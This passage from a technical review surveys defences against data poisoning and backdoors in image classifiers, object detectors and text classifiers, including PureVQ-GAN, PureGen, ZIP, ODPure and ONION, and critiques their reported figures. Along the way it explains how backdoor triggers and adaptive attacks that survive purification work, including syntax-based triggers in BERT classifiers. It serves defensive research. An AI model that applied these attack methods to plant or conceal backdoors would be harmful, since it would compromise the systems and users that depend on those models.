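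$$W = \max_{g}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g\big(f(x_i+\delta_i)\big) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g\big(f(r_j)\big)\right]$$

The maximum is taken over functions $g$ whose output never changes faster than their input. The defender alternates between training a neural network to approximate the best $g$ and adjusting the changes $\delta_i$ to reduce $W$ while keeping them small. Huang and colleagues also used Mendata to remove the hidden marks that some people put in their images to detect whether a company has trained a model on those images without permission. Purification cannot distinguish these marks from an attacker's poison.

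*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022), by Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, describes a defence that needs no clean data. It is based on the observation that poisoned images create small regions where the training loss is unusually high. To break these up, the defence adds random noise and "friendly" noise to every image. The friendly noise is as large as possible without changing the predictions of a model trained on the suspect data. Huang and colleagues object that this model has learned from the poisoned images and differs from the one the defender will eventually train.

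### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Branch and colleagues compared PureVQ-GAN with the other defences by training ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on purified CIFAR-10 data. They describe each attack as poisoning 1% of the training images, typically changing each pixel by at most 8/255 or 16/255 of the brightness range.

Of the three attacks, only Narcissus, a clean-label attack, is a backdoor. The attacker lays a faint pattern over whole images of the target class and later adds the same pattern to other images. Gradient Matching and Bullseye Polytope need no trigger, and each targets a single image. Gradient Matching alters the poisoned images so that training on them pushes the model's weights in the same direction as training on the target image with a wrong label. Bullseye Polytope arranges the poisoned images around the target image in the model's feature space.

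In the table, each cell gives the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, both in per cent.

| Defence | Gradient Matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.00 / 94.84 | 43.95 / 94.89 | 46.00 / 89.84 |
| EPIC (filter) | 10.00 / 85.14 | 27.31 / 82.20 | 42.00 / 81.95 |
| Friendly noise | 0.00 / 91.15 | 8.32 / 91.01 | 8.00 / 87.82 |
| JPEG compression | 0.00 / 90.00 | 1.78 / 92.94 | 0.00 / 90.40 |
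| PureGen, diffusion | 0.00 / 90.93 | 1.64 / 90.99 | 0.00 / 91.53 |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1.00 / 92.98 | 1.39 / 92.92 | 0.00 / 87.52 |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0.00 / 92.80 | 1.64 / 94.61 | 0.00 / 91.43 |

All rows except the last repeat figures that Bhat and colleagues published. The Bullseye Polytope figures come from a test that Bhat and colleagues label as 10% poisoned, not 1%.

JPEG compression gives most of the protection because it discards fine detail, and faint perturbations consist largely of fine detail. It cut the Narcissus attack's success rate from 43.95% to 1.78%, and PureVQ-GAN brought the rate only 0.14 points lower. A classifier with 94.61% accuracy that ignored the trigger would still send about 0.6% of images to the target class if its mistakes were spread evenly over the other classes.

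The JPEG row makes compression look worse than it is. Bhat and colleagues tested four quality levels, and the row uses a different one for each attack: 25 for Gradient Matching, 75 for Narcissus and 50 for Bullseye Polytope. A defender has to choose a level before knowing the attack, but quality 50 would have worked against all three, with attack success rates of 0%, 1.70% and 0% and accuracies of 91.70%, 91.83% and 90.40%. PureVQ-GAN is between 1.0 and 2.8 points more accurate than JPEG at that setting but protects almost no better.

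The largest gain, on Narcissus, may overstate the difference. The same purifier and classifier reached 92.80% accuracy in the Gradient Matching test and 94.61% in the Narcissus test, although both attacks poison 500 images. For friendly noise and both versions of PureGen, the two accuracies differ by less than 0.2 points. Branch and colleagues don't explain the gap. They attribute the high accuracy to reconstructions with a signal-to-noise ratio above 40 decibels. That ratio means a typical error of about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, which would be surprisingly small for an image rebuilt from 576 bits.

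PureVQ-GAN also learned from CIFAR-10 itself, whereas PureGen learned from other photographs. Bhat and colleagues call a purifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images a "cheating" baseline, because its training data includes the originals of the poisoned images. PureVQ-GAN learned only from the poisoned set, which any defender would have, so the comparison is a fair test of what a defender can achieve. But some of its advantage may come from the training data rather than the codebook. PureVQ-GAN also purifies the images that the finished classifier receives, which PureGen doesn't, and Branch and colleagues don't measure how much purifying the training images and purifying the classifier's inputs each contribute.

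### One filter among many

EPIC, the only filter in the table, performs poorly. While a classifier trains, EPIC checks how each image would change the weights and drops images whose effect resembles that of few others. Bhat and colleagues tried three settings. Against Gradient Matching, the attack's success rate was 34% at the mildest setting and 10% at the harshest, but accuracy fell from 91.27% to 85.14%. No setting brought Narcissus's success rate below 27%. All 500 Narcissus images carry the same pattern, so their effects may be too similar to one another for EPIC to drop them.

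We can learn little about other filters from these results. Neither set of experiments includes FLARE, which Hou and colleagues published before PureVQ-GAN appeared, so the table doesn't show whether a purifier would beat it. FLARE discards so few clean images from CIFAR-10 that it should avoid most of the accuracy loss seen with EPIC.

### How much the zeros prove

In the Gradient Matching test, Bhat and colleagues used 100 public poisoned datasets, each aimed at a single image. They trained one classifier on each dataset and counted how many of the 100 target images were assigned to the attacker's class. For Bullseye Polytope, they used 50 such datasets. A result of 0% therefore means that the attack failed in all 100 attempts for Gradient Matching, or all 50 for Bullseye Polytope.

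If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is about 3% for 100 attempts and about 6% for 50. PureGen's 1% against Gradient Matching differs from plain JPEG's 0% by one image. Branch and colleagues don't report how many attempts their own 0% results are based on.

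Bhat and colleagues repeated both tests with three different random starting points, and some of the 0% results rose above zero. JPEG averaged 0.67% against each attack, and so did PureGen's diffusion version against Bullseye Polytope. The diffusion version stayed at 0% against Gradient Matching in all three rounds, but the rounds reused the same 100 datasets, so they are weaker evidence than 300 separate attacks would be.

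For Narcissus, the success rate is an average over ten classifiers, one for each target class, and each classifier is tested on thousands of images. The two PureGen versions, PureVQ-GAN and JPEG all have rates between 1.39% and 1.78%, and the standard deviation between classes is about one percentage point, so their order could easily change in another experiment.

A low average can also hide a class that the defence fails to protect. Friendly noise reduced Narcissus's average success rate to 8.32%, but the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time in the worst class. The worst-class rate was 4.13% with JPEG and below 3% with both versions of PureGen. When Bhat and colleagues used 80 training passes instead of 200, friendly noise did as well as the purifiers in every class, so even a small change in training can determine whether a defence works.

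### Stronger attacks and harder images

Bhat and colleagues also made Narcissus stronger by doubling the limit on the perturbation, poisoning ten times as many images, or both. When 10% of the training images are poisoned, every image in the target class carries the trigger. The table gives the average attack success rate in per cent.

| Perturbation limit and share poisoned | No defence | JPEG, quality 25 | PureGen, diffusion | PureGen, energy-based |
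|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, 1% | 40.33 | 1.82 | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| 8/255, 10% | 96.27 | 16.95 | 6.38 | 52.48 |
| 16/255, 1% | 83.63 | 11.85 | 5.21 | 7.35 |
| 16/255, 10% | 99.35 | 79.28 | 69.38 | 77.50 |

The attack success rate against the energy-based version rose from 1.59% to 52.48% when only the number of poisoned images changed, from 500 to 5,000. The perturbation limit was the same, so the purifier probably left a similar remnant of the trigger in each poisoned image both times. The classifier failed to learn this remnant from 500 images, but with 5,000 the attack often succeeded. A low success rate when 1% of the images are poisoned is therefore no evidence that the purifier has removed the trigger.

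With both changes at once, no defence worked. The best one alternated short runs of the two PureGen versions five times, and the attack still succeeded 53.79% of the time. Bhat and colleagues found this combination by testing many settings against Narcissus, which a defender without a sample of the attack couldn't do.

Another of their combinations ranks the images by energy and purifies only the upper half. Against the stronger perturbation at 1%, this kept accuracy at 90.52%, compared with 86.16% when the diffusion model purified every image, while the attack's success rate rose only from 5.21% to 5.74%. Even a crude guess about which images are suspicious can therefore recover some of the accuracy lost to purification.

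The purifiers had a clearer advantage over JPEG on other image collections. On CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but more varied pictures, Narcissus succeeded 18.89% of the time after JPEG compression, compared with 7.73% after the energy-based version of PureGen and 4.76% after the diffusion version. In the worst class, the attack succeeded 92.12% of the time after JPEG compression. However, Bhat and colleagues reused the JPEG quality they had chosen for CIFAR-10, and stronger compression might have done better.

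In a test on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, JPEG compression and the energy-based version of PureGen gave similar protection, with 8% and 6% of attacks succeeding. But the classifier trained on JPEG-compressed images was only 50.42% accurate, compared with 64.98% for the energy-based version and 54.53% for the diffusion version. Fine detail matters more when there are many similar classes, so a purifier that preserves it is most useful on datasets like this.

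### Attackers who know about the purifier

An attacker who expects a purifier can design poison to survive it, which is called an adaptive attack. Branch and colleagues do not report testing PureVQ-GAN against one. Wang and colleagues designed one against ECLIPSE and report that the defence still worked. They also point out that defences based on simple compression or greyscale conversion are vulnerable to adaptive attacks, as the researchers who proposed these defences had acknowledged. All the good JPEG results above come from attackers who made no allowance for compression.

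Bhat and colleagues tested PureGen against a Narcissus attacker who has a copy of the energy-based model that purifies the images. Narcissus trains a substitute classifier, then adjusts the trigger until it fools that classifier. The attacker can insert the purifier at either stage or both. PureGen kept the attack's average success rate below 1.6% in every version.

This is encouraging, but the test was narrow. It covered only three of the ten target classes. The attacker simulated 50 Langevin steps, while PureGen usually uses 150, and never simulated the diffusion version. When the attacker inserted the purifier at both stages, the search for a trigger failed, and the resulting trigger succeeded only 3.04% of the time against an undefended classifier. That attack therefore doesn't show how well PureGen would resist an effective one. Inserting the purifier only when adjusting the trigger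 gave a fairer test, because that attack succeeded 46.82% of the time against an undefended classifier.

Bhat and colleagues also left out a multiplier from the original Narcissus procedure, so the trigger was no stronger in testing than in training. A real attacker can plant a faint trigger and later use a stronger one, as Qi and colleagues did to get past filters. A remnant too weak to matter in these tests might then be enough for the attack to work.

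### When the purifier learns from poisoned images

A purifier that has learned the trigger as part of an ordinary image may rebuild it. Bhat and colleagues tested this by putting Narcissus triggers for all ten classes into PureGen's training data. With the weaker perturbation of 8/255 in both places, the attack's success rate stayed below 2% for both versions of PureGen.

With 16/255 in both places, the energy-based version let the attack succeed 17.73% of the time, up from 8.73% when it had learned from clean images, and the success rate in the worst class rose from 23.05% to 44.15%. With the diffusion version, the attack's success rate fell slightly, from 4.61% to 2.90%, but the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 90.31% to 83.74%.

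Bhat and colleagues think it unlikely that an attacker could reach both the purifier's training data and the classifier's. Branch and colleagues trained PureVQ-GAN on the same dataset as the classifier, so an attacker who poisons the classifier's data also poisons the purifier's. The low attack success rates they report are therefore for a purifier trained on poisoned data. They attribute these rates to the 99% of training images that are clean, from which the discriminator learns what a normal image looks like. They didn't train a purifier on only clean data for comparison, and all three of their attacks use faint perturbations. The diffusion model that Zhou and colleagues trained on poisoned data failed against a visible BadNets patch, a kind of trigger that Branch and colleagues didn't test.

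## Cleaning inputs to a model that may already be backdoored

A defender who receives a finished model can only clean its inputs, and has to clean every one while somebody waits for the answer.

### Cutting out the trigger and repainting the gap

Februus, published in 2020, was an early purifier for this setting. It uses Grad-CAM to find the region of an image that most influenced the model's answer. It cuts that region out, and a generative network fills the gap to match the surroundings. If a yellow square on a stop sign most influenced the answer, Februus removes the square and paints more sign in its place.

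Februus works only if the trigger sits in one small region. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, tested it on CIFAR-10 against several attacks. It cut the success rate of BadNets, which uses a small patch, from 99.88% to 2.22%. WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly, still succeeded 49.55% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell from 94.53% to 69.36%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Februus cut clean accuracy by more than half, perhaps because the most influential region of a clean photograph is often the object.

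Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, found a similar weakness in BDMAE, a newer method that masks the suspected region and fills it in with an autoencoder. On CIFAR-10, BDMAE reduced the attack success rate to 1.12% for BadNets but left it at 99.88% for Blended, an attack that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image.

### ZIP: blur the image, then restore the detail

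Shi and colleagues propose ZIP, a defence that damages the whole image, without trying to find the trigger, and then uses a ready-made diffusion model to restore what the damage removed. The defender needs no clean images and no access to the backdoored model beyond sending it inputs and reading its outputs.

The damage is a linear transformation, written as a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ (unrelated to the attacker's function $A$ in the definition of attack success rate). For blurring, $\mathbf{A}$ divides the image into small square blocks and replaces each block with its average. A second matrix, $\mathbf{A}^\dagger$, turns the averages back into a full-sized image by copying each one across its block. Any image $x$ is then the sum of two parts:

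$$x = \mathbf{A}^\dagger\mathbf{A}x + (\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{A}^\dagger\mathbf{A})x$$

ZIP splits an image into a blurred version and the detail that blurring removes. If a block of four pixels has brightness 10, 20, 30 and 40, the blurred part is 25 everywhere and the detail is −15, −5, 5 and 15. ZIP takes the blurred part from the input and the detail from the diffusion model. The input supplies a quarter of the numbers in the finished image when the blocks are two by two pixels, and a sixteenth when they are four by four.

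ZIP starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, as a diffusion model does when it creates a new picture. Left alone, the model would draw something unrelated to the input. At each step $t$, ZIP therefore replaces the blurred part of the unfinished picture $x_t$ with the blurred part of the input:

$$\hat{x}_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathbf{A}^\dagger\mathbf{A}(x+p) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathbf{A}^\dagger\mathbf{A}\,\varepsilon_t + (\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{A}^\dagger\mathbf{A})\,x_t$$

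Here $p$ is the change the trigger makes to the clean image $x$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. $\bar\alpha_t$ rises from almost 0, when the image is all noise, to 1, when it is finished. The first two terms give the blurred part of the input with the right amount of noise for step $t$, and the last term keeps the detail the model has generated so far.

The input's blurred part still contains a blurred trigger, $\mathbf{A}^\dagger\mathbf{A}p$. Early on, noise swamps it, but it matters more as the picture clears. ZIP therefore lets the correction fade:

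$$\tilde{x}_t = (1-\bar\alpha_t^{\lambda})\,\hat{x}_t + \bar\alpha_t^{\lambda}\,x_t$$

Towards the end, the diffusion model finishes the picture with little reference to the input. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the correction fade sooner, which leaves the model freer to remove the trigger but also to change the content. ZIP can use several transformations at once by averaging the corrected pictures. For CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues combined blurring with conversion to greyscale.

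### How well ZIP worked

Shi and colleagues tested ZIP on backdoored classifiers for CIFAR-10, for German traffic signs, and for Imagenette (larger photographs in ten classes). They did not test it against WaNet. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, except in the last column, which gives the share of triggered images that the model classified correctly after ZIP. All figures are in per cent.

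| Images and attack | No defence | Blurring only | ZIP | Triggered images correct after ZIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 99.98 / 82.31 | 21.78 / 58.19 | 5.53 / 78.97 | 79.10 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 99.96 / 80.26 | 3.04 / 55.91 | 7.75 / 72.62 | 57.98 |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 99.99 / 96.53 | 7.33 / 95.98 | 6.19 / 96.18 | 96.03 |
| Traffic signs, Blended | 99.89 / 96.58 | 11.07 / 93.68 | 8.53 / 95.74 | 81.27 |
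| Imagenette, BadNets | 94.53 / 84.99 | 16.45 / 81.47 | 7.55 / 84.05 | 83.97 |
| Imagenette, Blended | 99.85 / 86.14 | 79.41 / 78.95 | 8.35 / 81.42 | 78.36 |

On traffic signs, BadNets succeeded against ZIP less often than the reported attack success rate of 6.19%. The model classified 96.03% of the triggered signs correctly, so it misclassified less than 4%. The attack success rate can be higher than that only if it also counts signs that already belonged to the target class. These make up about 5.7% of the test set, so very few real attacks succeeded.

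The Blended attack is harder to undo because its pattern covers the whole image, so removing it also removes some of the content. On CIFAR-10, ZIP stopped most of the attacks, but the model still misclassified 42% of the triggered images.

The diffusion model added little on traffic signs with a BadNets patch, where blurring alone did almost as well. It helped much more on CIFAR-10, where blurring alone lowered clean accuracy by about 24 points, compared with 3 to 8 for ZIP. Diffusion without blurring did badly against a visible patch. When Shi and colleagues applied the noise-and-denoise procedure from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* to Imagenette, BadNets still succeeded 91.41% of the time.

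Shi and colleagues call ZIP "zero-shot", meaning that it works without knowledge of the attack, but they chose some of its settings according to the attack. They set $\lambda$ to 2 for Blended and 10 for the others. On Imagenette, they used blocks of two by two pixels against BadNets and four by four against Blended. With the smaller blocks, Blended would have succeeded 26.11% of the time instead of 8.35%. Using the larger blocks against both attacks would have lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points in the BadNets test, so a defender could use one block size for both. Shi and colleagues give no such comparison for $\lambda$.

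ZIP also depends on the diffusion model having been trained on images similar to those it has to restore. Shi and colleagues warn that ZIP may work less well on highly specialised images and suggest fine-tuning the diffusion model on a sample of them, which would bring back the need for clean data.

### What ZIP's theorem bounds

Shi and colleagues prove a theorem about ZIP that could easily pass for a security guarantee. It compares the picture $\hat{x}_t$ with the picture $x_t$ that an ideal version of ZIP, which knew the trigger and could subtract it, would have at the same step. Let $\delta'_t$ be what remains of the difference after allowing for the blurred trigger:

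$$\delta'_t = \hat{x}_t - \big(x_t + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathbf{A}^\dagger\mathbf{A}p\big)$$

The theorem limits the blurred part of this error:

$$\lVert \mathbf{A}\delta'_t \rVert \le \frac{(1-\bar\alpha_t)\sqrt{\alpha_{t+1}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}}\,\lVert\mathbf{A}\rVert\,\lVert\varepsilon'_{t+1}\rVert$$

Here $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, and $\varepsilon'_t$ is the amount by which the blurred trigger changes the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. The bound shows that the errors from ignoring the trigger don't build up from step to step. In the finished picture, the blurred part of the error is zero:

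$$\hat{x}_0 = x_0 + \mathbf{A}^\dagger\mathbf{A}p + \delta'_0, \qquad \mathbf{A}\delta'_0 = 0$$

The reconstructed image is therefore the clean image plus the blurred trigger, plus an error in the fine detail that the theorem doesn't bound. The theorem covers only the reconstruction, not the backdoored classifier, so it can't bound the attacker's success rate. If the classifier responds to the blurred trigger, the attack works, however small the reconstruction error.

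The Blended attack on Imagenette succeeded 79.41% of the time after plain blurring, which leaves exactly $\mathbf{A}^\dagger\mathbf{A}p$ in the image. Shi and colleagues also tried restoring the blurred images with DDNM, an earlier diffusion method that keeps its output consistent with the blurred image. The attack then succeeded 93.37% of the time, because DDNM restored the trigger pattern along with the picture.

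ZIP's 8.35% in the same test is probably due in large part to the fading correction, which lets the diffusion model depart from the blurred input. But the theorem that a remnant of the trigger survives covers only ZIP without the fading, so it doesn't apply to the version that Shi and colleagues tested.

### When cleaning the input activates the backdoor

An attacker who knows that the defender uses ZIP can train the model to respond to what ZIP leaves behind. Shi and colleagues tried this by adding triggers to 5% of the training images, purifying those images with ZIP, and giving them the target label. At test time, they added the original trigger to clean images.

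Without any defence, the original BadNets trigger now worked only 24.00% of the time, because the model had learned the purified version instead. When the defender cleaned the inputs with the same blurring and greyscale conversion, the rate rose to 79.89%. For Blended, it rose from 21.83% to 75.21%. ZIP made both attacks more successful because it converted the original trigger into the version the model had learned.

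Changing the transformation helped in some cases. With blurring alone, the attack success rates were 18.47% for BadNets and 28.83% for Blended; with greyscale conversion alone, they were 73.52% and 40.71%. Shi and colleagues recommend that defenders use diverse transformations, since an attacker may not know which one to expect. They did not test an attacker who responds by training on several transformations, which is possible.

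ShrinkPad, a simpler defence than ZIP, has the same problem. It changes the size and position of the image so that the trigger no longer appears where the model was trained to respond to it. Shi and colleagues tested it against PhysicalBA, an attack whose trigger varies in position and appearance. On Imagenette, ShrinkPad raised the attack's success rate from 72.94% to 96.81%, while ZIP reduced it to 10.91%.

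### Learning to undo an estimated backdoor

ZIP treats the model as a black box. A defender who can examine the model's internals and has some clean images can instead estimate what the trigger does and train a purifier to reverse it. Xu and colleagues do this in three stages, using 5% of the clean training images.

The first stage separates the features that the model uses for ordinary images from the rest. Let $S_a(x)$ be the features that the convolutional layers compute and $S_b$ the final layers that turn them into an answer. Xu and colleagues look for a mask $m$, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 with one for each feature, that minimises

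$$L\big(S_b(S_a(x)\odot m),\,y\big) - L\big(S_b(S_a(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big)$$

where $L$ measures how wrong the answer is and $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its own number. The features that the mask keeps should be enough for the right answer, and those it discards should give a wrong one. Any features that serve only the backdoor should be among the discarded ones.

In the second stage, a generator network $G$ learns to imitate the attacker. It slightly alters each clean image so that the discarded features change as much as possible while the kept ones stay the same. Neither stage has to search every class in turn, as Neural Cleanse does, or assume a shape for the trigger.

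In the third stage, a second network $\hat{G}$ learns to turn the altered image $G(x)$ back into $x$. Its training loss for altered images is

$$L\big(f(\hat{G}(G(x))),\,y\big) + \lVert S_a(x)-S_a(\hat{G}(G(x)))\rVert + \lVert x-\hat{G}(G(x))\rVert$$

The three terms penalise differences from the correct answer, the original features and the original pixels. A corresponding loss on clean images trains $\hat{G}$ to leave them unchanged. Training then alternates between the generator and the purifier, much as in AIF by Do and colleagues. Alternating repeatedly reduced the success rate of BadNets from 16.27% to 1.23%.

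The table compares the purifier with Februus and ShrinkPad. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Images and attack | No defence | Februus | ShrinkPad | Purifier by Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 99.88 / 92.82 | 2.22 / 90.14 | 2.04 / 84.21 | 1.23 / 90.28 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 97.31 / 93.08 | 5.04 / 82.92 | 75.13 / 82.69 | 1.00 / 89.13 |
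| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 99.59 / 94.53 | 49.55 / 69.36 | 96.56 / 45.60 | 1.60 / 89.14 |
| ImageNet subset, BadNets | 99.98 / 73.23 | 2.83 / 34.03 | 11.13 / 70.66 | 7.90 / 68.63 |
| ImageNet subset, Blended | 99.99 / 72.38 | 66.23 / 33.01 | 99.08 / 68.96 | 1.41 / 68.87 |
| ImageNet subset, WaNet | 99.85 / 74.44 | 32.64 / 33.88 | 96.35 / 71.18 | 0.14 / 69.36 |

The purifier is the only one of the three that works against WaNet. It lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 to 5.4 points in these tests, even though half of its training teaches it to leave clean images unchanged.

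The method assumes that ordinary features and backdoor features are at least partly separate. Qi and colleagues designed their attacks to break this assumption. Xu and colleagues tested one of those attacks, and the purifier reduced its success rate from 81.46% to 4.84%. They also trained a backdoored model whose backdoor features could classify clean images correctly, which directly undermines the first stage. That attack succeeded 5.32% of the time. Both rates are higher than the 1.23% for ordinary BadNets, but still low.

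The neural polarizer, a defence from 2023, moves the cleaning step inside the network by inserting a small trainable layer between two existing layers. All the original weights stay unchanged. The new layer learns to suppress the features that a trigger produces, using a few clean images and copies altered to imitate a trigger. It then filters every input, as a purifier does, but works on features instead of pixels. Like the purifier by Xu and colleagues, the defence needs clean images and access to the model's internals.

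### Forty-five copies and a vote

A backdoor can do more kinds of damage to an object detector than to a classifier, which gives only one answer for each image. A detector has to find every object, draw a box around it and label it, so a backdoor can make it mislabel objects, miss them, or report objects that aren't there. In *ODPure*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026) present a purifier for object detectors. They assume that the attacker poisoned the training data and that the defender has no clean data, doesn't know the trigger, and can only send images to the detector and read its output.

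ODPure relies on triggers and real objects responding differently to image corruption. When Zeng and colleagues corrupted images, some types of corruption disabled the trigger and others hardly affected it, while the detection of real objects declined more evenly. A defender can't know which type will work, so ODPure makes 45 copies of each image, using 15 types of corruption, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths. A diffusion-based restoration model repairs each copy, and the detector then processes all 45.

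ODPure pools the resulting boxes and compares those that have the same label. The distance between two boxes is

$$D = (1-\text{IoU}) + d$$

where IoU is the area that the boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and $d$ is the distance between their centres, scaled to the size of the image. A clustering algorithm looks for groups of at least ten boxes that lie close together. ODPure keeps the most confident box in each group and discards boxes that belong to no group. An object can therefore survive with support from fewer than a quarter of the copies, which helps real objects that most corruptions obscure but also gives false ones a chance.

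Zeng and colleagues measured accuracy by mean average precision, which rewards correct labels on boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5. In one test on COCO, a large set of everyday scenes, a half-transparent chessboard pattern made the YOLOv5 detector mislabel objects 94.6% of the time and cut its precision from 52.8% to 0.4%. ODPure reduced the attack success rate to 1.5% and restored precision to 52.0%. ZIP reduced the success rate to 2.8% but restored precision to only 30.6%. Zeng and colleagues explain that a detector needs sharp edges to place its boxes, and a purifier with one fixed strength tends to be either too weak to remove the trigger or so strong that it blurs the edges.

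They also tried a plain white patch because they thought a trigger without fine detail would survive corruption better. The table gives the percentage attack success rate before and after ODPure for the same detector and scenes.

| Attack | Chessboard trigger | White trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled objects | 94.6 → 1.5 | 95.0 → 62.3 |
| Missed objects | 99.9 → 25.4 | 96.1 → 56.4 |
| Invented objects | 99.8 → 0.0 | 88.2 → 57.0 |

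More than half of the attacks using the white patch still succeeded. Zeng and colleagues write that ODPure reduces the success rate of these attacks by over 60%, but their detailed results show reductions of between 22% and 56% across two detectors and two sets of images. Blurring turns a fine chessboard grey but leaves a white patch mostly white, so the restoration model may treat the patch as part of the scene. A trigger that looks like a real object also survived more often than the chessboard.

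Voting contributes less to ODPure's defence than restoration does. In the test with missed objects on COCO, ODPure without the restoration step left the attack success rate at 94.5%, so voting on damaged copies achieved almost nothing. With restoration but only one corruption, a moderate blur, the rate was 30.0%, compared with 25.4% for all 45 copies. The gap was wider on a second set of images, at 37.4% and 20.8%. However, Zeng and colleagues chose that blur because it had worked best against this trigger, which a defender wouldn't have known.

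### The running cost of cleaning every query

The table compares the requirements and drawbacks of each method. The last column gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points. These losses were measured on different models and images, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Clean data | Access to the model | Delay per image | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Februus | Images to train the repainting network | Internals | One search and one repainting | 2.6 to 27.6 on CIFAR-10 |
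| ZIP | None | Queries only | About 2.3 seconds | 0.4 to 7.6 |
| Purifier by Xu and colleagues | 5% of the training set | Internals | One pass through a network | 2.5 to 5.4 |
| ODPure | None | Queries only, 45 per image | About 15 seconds | Up to 2.7, with a chessboard trigger present |

Except for ODPure, the losses are for clean images passed through a backdoored model. In seven of the twelve ODPure tests with the chessboard trigger, precision rose above the undefended detector's precision on clean images. Zeng and colleagues think the restoration model also repairs ordinary flaws such as compression marks.

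The methods that need the least preparation are the slowest to run. Xu and colleagues estimate the backdoor in about a minute on CIFAR-10 and train their purifier once, after which each image needs only one quick pass. ZIP and ODPure need no preparation but run a diffusion model on every query. In the speed test by Shi and colleagues, the classifier took 0.036 seconds per image alone and 2.32 seconds with ZIP, about 65 times as long. At that speed, a service handling a million images a day would need about 26 graphics cards of the same kind, running constantly, just for the cleaning. ODPure takes 15 seconds per image, so the service would need more than 170 of the slightly faster cards that Zeng and colleagues used.

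Delay can rule out a defence. Zeng and colleagues give autonomous driving as a main reason to protect object detectors, but a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 200 metres in 15 seconds. They suggest using ODPure for offline safety audits and dataset cleaning for now, and expect faster diffusion methods to shorten the delay.

Shi and colleagues offer two ways to speed up ZIP. One is to join 64 small images into one large image and purify them together, which cuts the average time to 0.07 seconds per image, including classification. This suits a service that receives many small images at once, but doesn't help with a single large photograph.

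Another way to speed up ZIP is to run a quick detector first and purify only the images it flags. In a test where 5% of the images were poisoned, this took an average of 0.06 seconds per image. That is surprisingly low, because purifying 5% of the images one by one would add more than 0.11 seconds to the average. Either the detector missed most of the poisoned images or the test purified the flagged ones more quickly than usual. The shortcut also makes ZIP depend on the detector, so any trigger the detector misses reaches the model unchanged.

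## Paraphrasing text to remove triggers

An image purifier can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see. Text has no equivalent, because it is made of separate words, and deleting or replacing one can reverse a sentence's meaning. A transforming defence for text therefore deletes or rewrites words to try to remove the trigger without changing the meaning.

### Deleting the words that don't fit

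Early attacks on text classifiers inserted rare strings such as "cf" or "tq" into ordinary sentences. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, proposed deleting any word whose removal makes the sentence much more predictable. GPT-2, an early language model, computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole sentence and the perplexity $p_i$ of the sentence without its $i$-th word. The word's suspicion score is

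$$s_i = p_0 - p_i$$

ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the classifier. It is a transforming defence because it filters individual words without flagging the sentence as poisoned.

In the sentence "Jagger the actor is someone you want to tq see again", ONION deleted both the trigger "tq", which scored 211, and the harmless word "Jagger", which scored 86. It deleted harmless words fairly often, leaving 71% of clean test sentences untouched, but the classifier's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

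In one test, a classifier built on the language model BERT sorted sentences from film reviews into positive and negative, and a rare trigger word made it call any sentence positive. ONION reduced the attack success rate from 100% to about 40%. ONION missed the trigger in roughly a quarter of the sentences, and the attack worked on all of those. Where it deleted the trigger, the classifier still gave the attacker's label 18% of the time. Some of those must be ordinary mistakes, because the classifier also mislabelled about one clean sentence in ten. Setting the threshold to zero, which requires no clean data, lowered the attack success rate to 15.6% but raised the loss of accuracy from 0.9 to 1.9 points.

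Later tests found larger drops in accuracy. In *BadActs*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured an average accuracy of 88.09% with ONION across sixteen tests, about 6 points below undefended models with no backdoor. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) reports that accuracy on film reviews fell from 95.3% to 56.2%, little better than guessing between two labels. The choice of threshold can't easily explain a fall that large, since a threshold of zero lowered accuracy by only about 2 points on average in the original tests.

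### Triggers made of syntax

*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021), from a group that overlaps with ONION's, introduced a trigger with no odd word for ONION to delete. An automatic paraphraser rewrites sentences so that each opens with a subordinate clause. "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." Only 0.01% of the original training sentences had this structure, so the classifier could easily learn to associate it with the attacker's label. Human annotators looking for machine-altered sentences rarely recognised these. They scored 9.9 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms, compared with 72.5 for sentences with a rare word inserted.

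Qi, Li and colleagues tested two defences that rewrite the whole sentence. Back-translation uses Google Translate to translate it into Chinese and back into English. The other defence uses the same kind of paraphraser as the attacker to give every sentence a very common structure, a subject followed by a predicate. The table shows attack success rates for BERT on film reviews, in per cent. The last column shows the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, which varied with the attack.

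| Defence | Rare word | Inserted sentence | Syntax | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
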